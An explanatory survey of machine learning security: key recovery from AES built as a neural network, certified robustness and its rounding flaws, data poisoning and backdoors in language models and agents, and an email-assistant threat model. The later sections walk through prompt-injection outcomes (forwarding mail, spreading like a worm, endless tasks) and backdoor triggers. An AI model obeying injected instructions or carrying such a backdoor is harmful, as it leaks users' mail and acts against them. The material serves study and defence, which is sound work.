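Ciphers work on bits, and neural networks work on real numbers. Putting a cipher inside a network shows how much this difference matters, because the cipher still has an exact specification and a key, and only the arithmetic changes. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) does this with AES, the most widely used cipher, using a 128-bit key. Such a network might be useful, for example, for checking that a prompt comes from an authorised user.

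The network consists of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. AES begins by comparing each message bit $x$ with a key bit $k$, and a network can do this with

$$\text{ReLU}(x-k)+\text{ReLU}(k-x)$$

For zeros and ones, this correctly gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. But an attacker can also submit $x=3$, and the result is then 3 if the key bit is 0 and 2 if it is 1.

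The attacker sees only the final ciphertext, not this intermediate value, and a careful designer would first clip every input to the range from 0 to 1. Shamir, a co-author of the work and co-inventor of RSA, explains in his slides how the attack gets around both obstacles. After the comparison, AES uses a fixed table to replace each group of eight bits with eight new bits. In the obvious network version of the table, a small change to the inputs slightly shifts an output bit of 1 but leaves an output bit of 0 unchanged. Only the input 01010010 makes all eight output bits 0.

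So the attacker tries each value in turn for the first eight message bits, nudging it slightly, until the nudge no longer changes the ciphertext. Suppose this happens at 11000110. The table's input must then be 01010010. The two values differ wherever a key bit is 1, so these eight key bits are 10010100. AES has 16 such groups with 256 possible values each, so the attacker has at most 4,096 values to try, compared with roughly $3\times10^{38}$ possible keys. The attack recovered the full key every time.

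Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected network that treats inputs below 0.33 as 0 and inputs above 0.66 as 1, and outputs only zeros if any input lies in between. They proved that an attacker who submits real numbers learns nothing more than one who submits only zeros and ones. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee recovered the protected version's key with 128 queries in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026). They used an input value that the network fails to round to a bit. Such a value exists in all four common number formats they tried, so greater precision doesn't help. An extra clipping step blocks their attack, but nobody has yet proved the whole construction secure with rounding included.

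A cipher has only a few legitimate input values, so its designer can make the network return zeros for everything else. This repair doesn't work for an image classifier, because the values in between are legitimate in a photograph and the classifier has to give a sensible answer for them.

### A classifier with a secret key

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to supply both the missing key and a reduction. Their defence gives each class of image a secret random string of $M$ bits and trains $M$ small classifiers, each of which learns to predict one bit of the string. For example, one classifier might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another learns a different split. To classify an image, the system returns the class whose string is nearest to the $M$ predicted bits. If that string differs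 from the predicted bits in more than a fraction $r$ of positions, the system declines to answer.

Two random strings differ in about half their bits. To make the system label a cat as a ship, an attacker therefore has to flip the outputs of many of the small classifiers without knowing which split any of them has learned. In the game that Shi and colleagues define, the attacker knows everything except the strings. The attacker submits a batch of queries, sees the answers, and must then alter a given image so that the system returns a wrong class.

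Their theorem turns any successful attack on the whole system into an attack on a single small classifier with a random split. Let $q$ be the share of such classifiers that even the best alteration fails to flip. If $r$ is below $q/2$, the attacker's chance of success is less than

$$e^{-2M(q/2-r)^2}$$

With $M=1{,}000$ small classifiers, $q=0.2$ and $r=0.05$, the bound is 0.7%. With 4,000 classifiers, it is about two in a billion. In theory, adding classifiers makes this system more secure, just as lengthening the key makes a cipher more secure.

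All of this assumes that $q$ is large enough, which is itself a claim about how classifiers respond to adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption by training 40 of the small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and running two known attacks. It held for most pairs of classes. But many images were vulnerable when the attacker tried to have them classified as "frog", apparently because the networks learned to detect frogs whichever split they were given. The proof also requires the attacker to choose all the queries before seeing any answers, so it doesn't cover attacks that adapt over tens of thousands of queries, although the system did resist attacks in experiments with ten rounds of adaptation.

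Nobody has derived the security of AES from a famous problem in mathematics either, but AES is the same function for everybody, so every attempt to break it tests the assumption that all its users rely on. Judson and Feigenbaum describe hardness assumptions as "separable", meaning that their truth doesn't depend on where someone uses them. The value of $q$, however, changes with the photographs, the network and the training method, so each designer has to measure it again, and can measure it only against the attacks that exist so far. The reduction is still useful, because a small classifier that the attacker can't query is easier to test than the whole system.

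### Randomized smoothing

The nearest thing to a security proof for a large classifier uses no hardness assumption. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

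Suppose the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up a share $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. If one knows only $p_A$, the safe assumption is that the runner-up takes everything else, and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

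The proof uses the overlap between the cloud of noisy copies around the original image and the cloud around a slightly moved one. An adversary wants the copies that drop out of the cloud to be those labelled with the top class. The worst classifier consistent with a 90% share divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For that classifier, moving the image a distance of 0.5 lowers the share to 61%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%. Any other classifier that starts with a 90% share keeps at least as large a share after the same move. The radius is also the largest that the shares can guarantee, because for any longer step some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

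The theorem holds for any network and, unlike a cipher's proof, for an adversary with unlimited computing power. But nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph and left a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of the photographs, and at radius 3 for 12%. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the picture, and the classifier for radius 3 was right on only 44% of unaltered photographs, compared with 67% for the one at radius 0.5.

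Larger radii also need more copies, even in the ideal case where every copy gets the same label. By the formula, going from a radius of $4\sigma$ to $5\sigma$ takes about 110 times as many copies. This extra work falls on the defender, whereas with a cipher, a small extra effort by Alice multiplies Eve's work.

The radii are small as well. A distance of 0.64 is enough to change one pixel value by 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. Spread over every value in a typical ImageNet photograph, it comes to less than half a level per value. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation of the camera can change the image by more than this. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. An adversary may also be able to make the system abstain by choosing an image for which the top two classes are almost tied.

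None of this applies to jailbreaks, where the attacker may type anything and no distance limit separates allowed inputs from forbidden ones. Rando and colleagues see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" until researchers can define the goal and limits of an attack.

### Where proofs fail in cryptography too

A security proof covers a mathematical description of a system, under stated assumptions. Cryptographic products whose designs have such proofs still fail, but the proof narrows down where the fault can be.

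Sometimes the model behind a security proof is wrong. The chosen-plaintext game gives Eve messages and ciphertexts, but a real attacker may also be able to measure the power a chip draws while it encrypts, and attackers have extracted AES keys that way. Other proofs idealise a component, and many of these treat a hash function, a fixed procedure for scrambling data, as if it were truly random. Judson and Feigenbaum note that cryptographers rely widely on this shortcut even though, in contrived cases, it yields security proofs for insecure schemes.

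Assumptions can fail without anyone solving the underlying problem. Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardised random number generator, relied on published constants, and the argument for its security held only if nobody had chosen them with a hidden purpose. The US National Security Agency almost certainly had, which would have allowed it to predict the output. Governments have also weakened sound designs by law, as when the United States required short keys in exported software.

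Faulty implementations are the most common cause. Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that one programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure, and that ordinary software testing won't reveal it. Certificates for classifiers have the same weakness, again because of rounding. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) wrote a one-line classifier that detects the traces rounding leaves when a computer adds noise to one particular number. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around that number, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. They warn that a dishonest company could use this trick to obtain false certificates from a regulator, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests. They also published a corrected procedure that needs almost no extra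 computation and gave nearly the same radii as the faulty one for the ordinary image classifiers they tested.

Voráček and Hein had to build their classifier for the purpose. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified models that used other certification methods. They searched just inside the certified radius of a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and found adversarial examples for up to 15% of the images they tried. The guarantee implies there should be none. Reducing each radius slightly isn't a reliable fix, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. They recommend calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the true value, so that the computed radius is never too large.

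## How are attacks on deployed AI systems described?

The robust loss describes a single adversary, who alters an image before it reaches a trained classifier. A company that deploys an AI system faces several more. Strangers write the system's training data, other firms supply its software and often the model itself, and anyone who can get a document into the model's input may influence what it does next.

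The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from a NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the adversary intervenes, and the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter that labels its inputs, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The March 2025 edition of the report was still the latest in December 2026.

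### From data collection to use

An email assistant, in which a language model reads a user's mail and sends replies, is one example of a deployed AI system. The model's developer first trains it to predict text from a large part of the public web, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of example conversations and human ratings. The company selling the assistant then adds written instructions and connects the model to the user's mailbox.

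The first possible adversary is a data contributor, since anyone can publish a web page. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a person who buys a listed domain can replace the pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, would cost about $60. Contractors who write example answers or rate the model's output could also poison the post-training data.

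Whoever trains the model has more power than a data contributor. Many companies build on a model from another firm, and a dishonest supplier can change the weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. Such changes can survive further training by the buyer, and cryptographers have proved that a buyer may be unable to detect some of them.

The supplier of random numbers is easier to overlook. Training software uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the examples and add noise. They come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a long sequence from one starting value, the seed. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, list what an adversary gains by controlling that sequence:

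- Choosing the order of the training examples can slow learning, make the model less accurate for one group of people, or implant a backdoor.
- Giving a network identical initial weights stops its units from learning different things.
- Tampering with the noise in randomized smoothing can produce a false certificate of robustness.
- Predicting the noise that is meant to hide individual records can expose private training data.

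An adversary can exploit a random number generator that is already weak or slip a bad one into a software library. Prabhu and colleagues found machine learning frameworks that set the seed from a fixed string or the system clock, which an outsider might guess. A cryptographic generator must produce output that no efficient program can tell from true randomness, but it is slower, and most training steps need only numbers with the right statistical distribution. Using a faster, non-cryptographic generator is therefore reasonable unless someone has a motive to predict or replace the numbers.

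Once the assistant is running, its user can send requests and read the answers. The last adversary is someone who writes content that the model reads, and this person needs no account with the company. For an email assistant, this is anyone who knows the user's address.

### The main attacks

| Attack | Adversary's goal | Access needed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Change the resulting model | Some of the training data | Training |
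| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Training data or weights, and usually later inputs | Training and use |
| Evasion | A wrong answer to an altered input | The input | Use |
| Membership inference | Learn whether a record was in the training data | Queries | Use |
| Model extraction | Copy the model or learn its weights | Queries | Use |
| Jailbreak | An answer the model should refuse | Queries, as the user | Use |
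| Prompt injection | Make the model follow the adversary's instructions | Content the model reads | Use |

*Evasion* is the use of adversarial examples against a finished model, as when the spam sender added "agenda" and "invoice" to an advertisement.

In *membership inference*, an adversary tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. This matters when being in the data is itself sensitive, for example in a study of patients with a rare disease. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. The simplest attack computes the average loss on the training examples and guesses "member" for any record whose loss is below that average. Researchers define success with a game much like the one for encryption, in which a referee trains a model either with or without the record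 and the adversary has to tell which.

*Model extraction* is easy for the spam filter that adds up word weights, if the filter reveals its scores. An email containing only "free" scores 2 and one containing only "pills" scores 3, so the adversary learns one weight per email. Large networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, but researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models by sending specially crafted queries. The adversary can still use a partial copy to prepare other attacks with something closer to white-box access.

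*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call the attack "indirect" prompt injection because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions typed by the user. The distinction matters for deciding whom to protect, because the user is the adversary in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect attack.

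### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and misuse

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applies computer security's three traditional categories of harm to machine learning. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the adversary chooses, and an attack on availability stops other people from getting useful outputs. For example, an attacker could recover private emails from a spam filter, get an advertisement past it, or poison it until it blocks so much legitimate mail that people turn it off.

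Vassilev and colleagues keep this scheme, with "privacy" in place of "confidentiality", and add a fourth goal, misuse, for generative AI. The addition is needed because a jailbreak fits the other three categories poorly. The service keeps running, no secret need leak, and the user gets what they asked for. A jailbreak could be classed as an integrity violation, since the model departs from its developer's intentions, but that category would then include both harm done to users and harm done by them.

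An attacker chooses a goal and a technique separately. For example, an injected instruction can attack availability by giving the assistant an endless task, integrity by making it summarise an email falsely, or privacy by making it forward mail to a stranger.

A cryptographer would notice that this taxonomy has no heading for resources, so an adversary with ten queries and one with ten million fall into the same class. It also classifies attacks that researchers have already found, whereas the threat model for a cipher specifies what the adversary has and then allows any strategy. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that defences in machine learning mostly lack proofs. They contrast this with modern cryptography, which they describe as often secure "in an information-theoretic sense", meaning against unlimited computing power. That is true of the one-time pad, but most ciphers in use depend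 on hardness assumptions. Cryptography still differs from machine learning in that it states the assumptions its security depends on.

### Does a real attacker need a small change?

For several years, most research on evasion used the rules behind the robust loss. The adversary receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that followed these rules, many of which cited security as the reason. They asked what real attackers have to preserve, and distinguished five cases:

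| What the adversary may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that must evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A television advertisement that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that must still run |
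| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down. Video pirates don't need subtle changes either, since people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture.

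Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they raise the model's error rate on ordinary images. A model that resists small changes may also fail to resist obvious ones. They took the classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small changes, and drew a line across each image at a random angle. Half the time, they found a line that fooled the classifier within six tries, although a person could still read the digit.

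Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an adversary can find and repeat them, so a defence could be worthwhile even if it causes some extra ordinary mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended image classifier outperformed an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method. Goodfellow also defended small changes as a subject for basic research. Neither point identifies the real attacker missing from the security claims, so the criticism of those claims stands.

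The limit on what an input may look like doesn't apply to language models, since a chatbot's user may type anything and has no onlooker to deceive. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaks in Morse code, which nobody would mistake for an ordinary request. An attacker who injects an instruction into an email can hide it in a part of the message that the screen doesn't display, so the instruction doesn't have to be subtle even if the user opens the same email. Both adversaries belong in the last row of the table. A threat model for a language model has to limit the adversary's access and resources, because it can't limit what the input looks like.

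### The 250-document experiment

Researchers on data poisoning usually made the doubtful assumption that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption poisoning a large model requires an enormous number of documents, and the danger seems to shrink as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double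 the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text it produced. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

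The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The same pattern appeared when the researchers further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model, on poisoned examples that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

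This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, who stated their limit on malicious errors as a percentage, because their theorem concerns the error rate on ordinary inputs. Ordinary users almost never type the trigger, so the backdoor barely raises that rate, and the developer's usual tests won't reveal it.

The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

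Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's scores on ordinary benchmarks were normal.

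The trigger in that test was a kind of file path that could appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker needed to control only the training data. Vassilev and colleagues, however, had written that backdoor attacks also require control of later inputs. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to plant, the rate fell to 10.5%.

These results don't extend the figure of 250 to agents. Here, 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The attack was weak, though the agent never ran the command without the trigger.

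Larger models can also retain less of a poisoning attack's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poisoned public discussions that favoured one named entity over another. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This differs from Hu and colleagues' result, possibly because clean post-training affects a model's general preferences but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor.

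Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example of a task shows the odd behaviour, the model can learn it as part of the task. With clean examples that lack both the trigger and the behaviour, the model can learn to link the two. The effect was strongest at intermediate mixtures, so a developer can't assume that more clean data of the same kind will weaken the backdoor.

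*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data also changes during training. A threat model for poisoning should therefore specify how many documents the adversary can place, at which stage of training, and what behaviour they are trying to produce, not just the percentage of data that is poisoned.

### How practitioners picture these threats

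People who build machine learning systems often don't use researchers' categories for attacks. For a study published in 2022, Lukas Bieringer, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly at European start-ups, and asked them to draw their systems and mark where attacks could happen. Many mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary computer security, such as keeping intruders out of a server. They also thought about whole workflows with many connected parts, whereas academic papers tend to study a single model.

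The first habit can leave some attacks unaddressed, because a password doesn't stop a poisoned web page or a misleading email. The second helps, since several of the adversaries described above never access the model directly. The sample was small and the interviews predate the spread of chatbots, so the findings can't show how common either habit is today.

For a 2020 study, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and poisoning was the attack that worried them most often. Much of the research at the time was about small changes to images.

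### A threat model for an email assistant

A written threat model forces a company to decide which adversaries it is defending against. For the email assistant, it might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| System | A language model that reads one user's mail and, when asked to, sends replies without showing them to the user first |
| What needs protection | The contents of the mailbox, what goes out in the user's name, and the user's ability to get work done |
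| Adversary | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Knowledge | The model's weights, the company's instructions and any defences, but not the other mail in the mailbox |
| Access | Can send any text, visible or hidden, with attachments, and can read every reply the assistant sends back |
| Resources | 100 emails to each user, unlimited practice on a private copy of the system, and 1,000 documents in the pretraining data |
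| The adversary wins if | The assistant reveals private mail to someone the user has not authorised, sends a message that the user's request did not call for, or fails to finish an ordinary request within five minutes |
| Assumed honest | The user, the company's staff, the mail provider, and the suppliers of the model and its software |

The line on knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The line on resources includes poisoned documents because the same attacker could plant a trigger in the training data and later send it by email. Jailbreaks are outside this threat model because the user is assumed to be honest. A company worried about customers using its assistant to write fraudulent mail would need a second threat model.

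Each way of winning corresponds to an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe. An email could tell the assistant to forward certain messages to the adversary. It could tell the assistant to send the same instruction to everyone in the user's address book, so that the attack spreads like a worm. It could also make the assistant start a task that never ends.

The number of users matters as much as the number of emails. Suppose a malicious email succeeds once in a thousand attempts. One email to a particular person will probably fail, but an adversary who emails 10,000 users once each will break into about ten mailboxes. Stealing anybody's bank details is therefore much easier than stealing a certain person's, and a company that tests only one mailbox will underestimate the danger.

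Part of the winning condition can be written as a security game. A referee hides a random six-digit number in an email from the user's bank. The adversary sends up to 100 emails, the user asks the assistant to answer the morning's mail, and the adversary reads the replies and guesses the number. A blind guess succeeds one time in a million, so a success rate well above that reveals a leak. An ordinary reply to the adversary's email can contain the number, so the adversary doesn't need the assistant to write to a strange address.

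This game detects only one kind of leak. The definition for ciphers covers every kind. In a game modeled on it, the adversary would write two versions of the bank's email, one chosen at random would go in the mailbox, and the adversary would have to say which it was. But that game would also count useful answers as failures. If a colleague asks whether the user is free on Thursday, a good reply depends on other mail and reveals something about it. The company first has to decide which facts the assistant may tell to whom. Ciphers don't require this decision, because Eve is never supposed to learn anything.

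## Who attacks AI systems, and what do they gain?

A threat model such as the one for the email assistant lists what an adversary could do, but doesn't cover whether anyone would bother to do it. Cryptographers can mostly ignore that question, because protecting a message against every efficient adversary takes Alice very little effort. Defending a model takes much more effort and usually works only partly, so companies have reason to ask which attacks are worth an attacker's time.

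### When an attack pays

In the simplest model, an attack pays when its chance of success $p$ times the value $V$ of a success exceeds the cost $c$ of an attempt:

$$pV>c$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a criminal emails malicious instructions to people's AI assistants. Each attempt costs one cent, a success is worth $50, and the tool that writes the emails cost 10,000 dollars to build. Better defences then lower the success rate from 0.5%:

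| Success rate | Average takings per attempt | Profit per attempt | Attempts needed to pay for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 cents | 24 cents | About 42,000 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents | About 670,000 |
| 0.005% | 0.25 cents | A loss of 0.75 cents | No number is enough |

If success becomes ten times rarer, each attempt is still profitable, but a criminal who can reach only 100,000 assistants would no longer recover the cost of the tool. Making success a hundred times rarer ends the attack. The fixed cost of the tool is often the larger one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that calculating an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". Engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark costs more.

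Many attacks that work in a demonstration never become crimes, because they would cost more to carry out at scale than they would earn. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts from the observation that most internet users seem to get through a year unharmed, although their defences have plenty of weak points. An attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that protecting against all attacks suits high-assurance settings but is "entirely inappropriate" for defending two billion people against financially motivated crime.

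### Phishing pages and Facebook spam

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta or Norton's research group, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it was uncertain about to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of those 100, 25 had a restyled company name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these, which don't require computing gradients, against text-recognition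 software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain how a phisher made a given page. Their sample also includes only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. Analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, so the most successful attacks are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

Their study of Facebook suggests why spammers there rarely use the methods in research papers. A post has to pass four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the fourth examines the content, yet most papers assume that attackers face only this layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and sending the same post twice may bring different responses. The email sender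 who kept rewording an advertisement until it reached the inbox would learn much less from each attempt on Facebook.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Research often uses the number of queries to measure how demanding an attack is, but this count leaves out the attackers' own work. The winners were two experts who submitted their last entry on day 42, while the fourth-placed team had automated its queries and probably spent little effort on them. The third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

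Academic research had concentrated on other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% reported experiments on images and 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27% never discussed cost. Apruzzese and colleagues still support academic research on adversaries with perfect knowledge, but they want threat models to also include what an attack would cost and earn.

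### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, published in 2025, go further and advise most companies not to build robust models for now. They compare an ordinary model that falls for every attack with a robust one that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $s$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is better only when

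$$z<sA$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one in every hundred inputs is an attack, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. That allows a drop of less than one percentage point, and robust models often lose more. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

The conclusion changes quickly if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. When a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

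$$z<\frac{ksA}{1-s+ks}$$

With one attack in a hundred, the robust model can now lose up to 8.7 points if $k$ is 10, and almost 48 points if $k$ is 100, and still be worth using. Raff and colleagues say that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover money it lent to an honest customer by mistake, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad.

The formula also treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers who find a model easy to fool will attack it more often. Raff and colleagues partly accept this. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route once companies have improved everything else, and they recommend planning for robustness in the long term.

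Much of Raff and colleagues' argument is that there are cheaper ways to make attacks rare. A company can require a credit card to use its model, retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its predictions. In one of their eight case studies, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax system's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or registering in person for a cryptographic key, would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser.

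Raff and colleagues' clearest case for a robust model is Cylance, an antivirus product. Researchers found that adding certain strings of text to malicious files made the product classify them as harmless. Anyone could install Cylance at home and study it, so the company couldn't restrict access as an online service can. They also recommend robust models for governments, for banks, and for firms whose models many other companies build on.

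Their claim that poisoning is unrealistic for the average company has held up less well. They argue partly that an attacker who must alter a lot of data has better uses for the effort, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each labelled example, which would expose later tampering but not a web page whose author was dishonest from the start.

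### Ordinary software around the model

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2020), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains that attackers seldom break encryption mathematically because everything around it is much less secure. He expects the same to be true of machine learning. Researchers printed a plastic turtle that a classifier classified as a gun from every angle. But an intruder in the system could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", which would work however robust the model was.

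A demonstration from July 2026 fits his prediction. Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser, ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the firm Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail. The fault was in ordinary code, so even a model that resisted every malicious instruction would still have run the task.

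Schneier still sees value in the mathematics. A spy who can break a cipher can read everyone's traffic at once, but has to break into computers one at a time. Strong encryption therefore forces even the NSA to choose its targets. He places attacks on models between these two. They go through the system's normal interface, which makes them safer for the attacker than a break-in, and they may reach more victims.

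Conventional attacks are also getting easier. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), Schneier described AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws as superhuman. He expects AI to become similarly good at repairing them, and thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

### Web pages that give orders to agents

Prompt injection attacks the model itself, but the attacker only has to plant some text, without using gradients or breaking into a system. If criminals avoided adversarial images because of the effort involved, prompt injection should have spread outside the laboratory sooner, and there is now evidence that it has.

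The broadest measurement comes from Google, which searched monthly archives of two to three billion public web pages. Its researchers looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had a language model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. (Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, begins its own article on the subject with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.)

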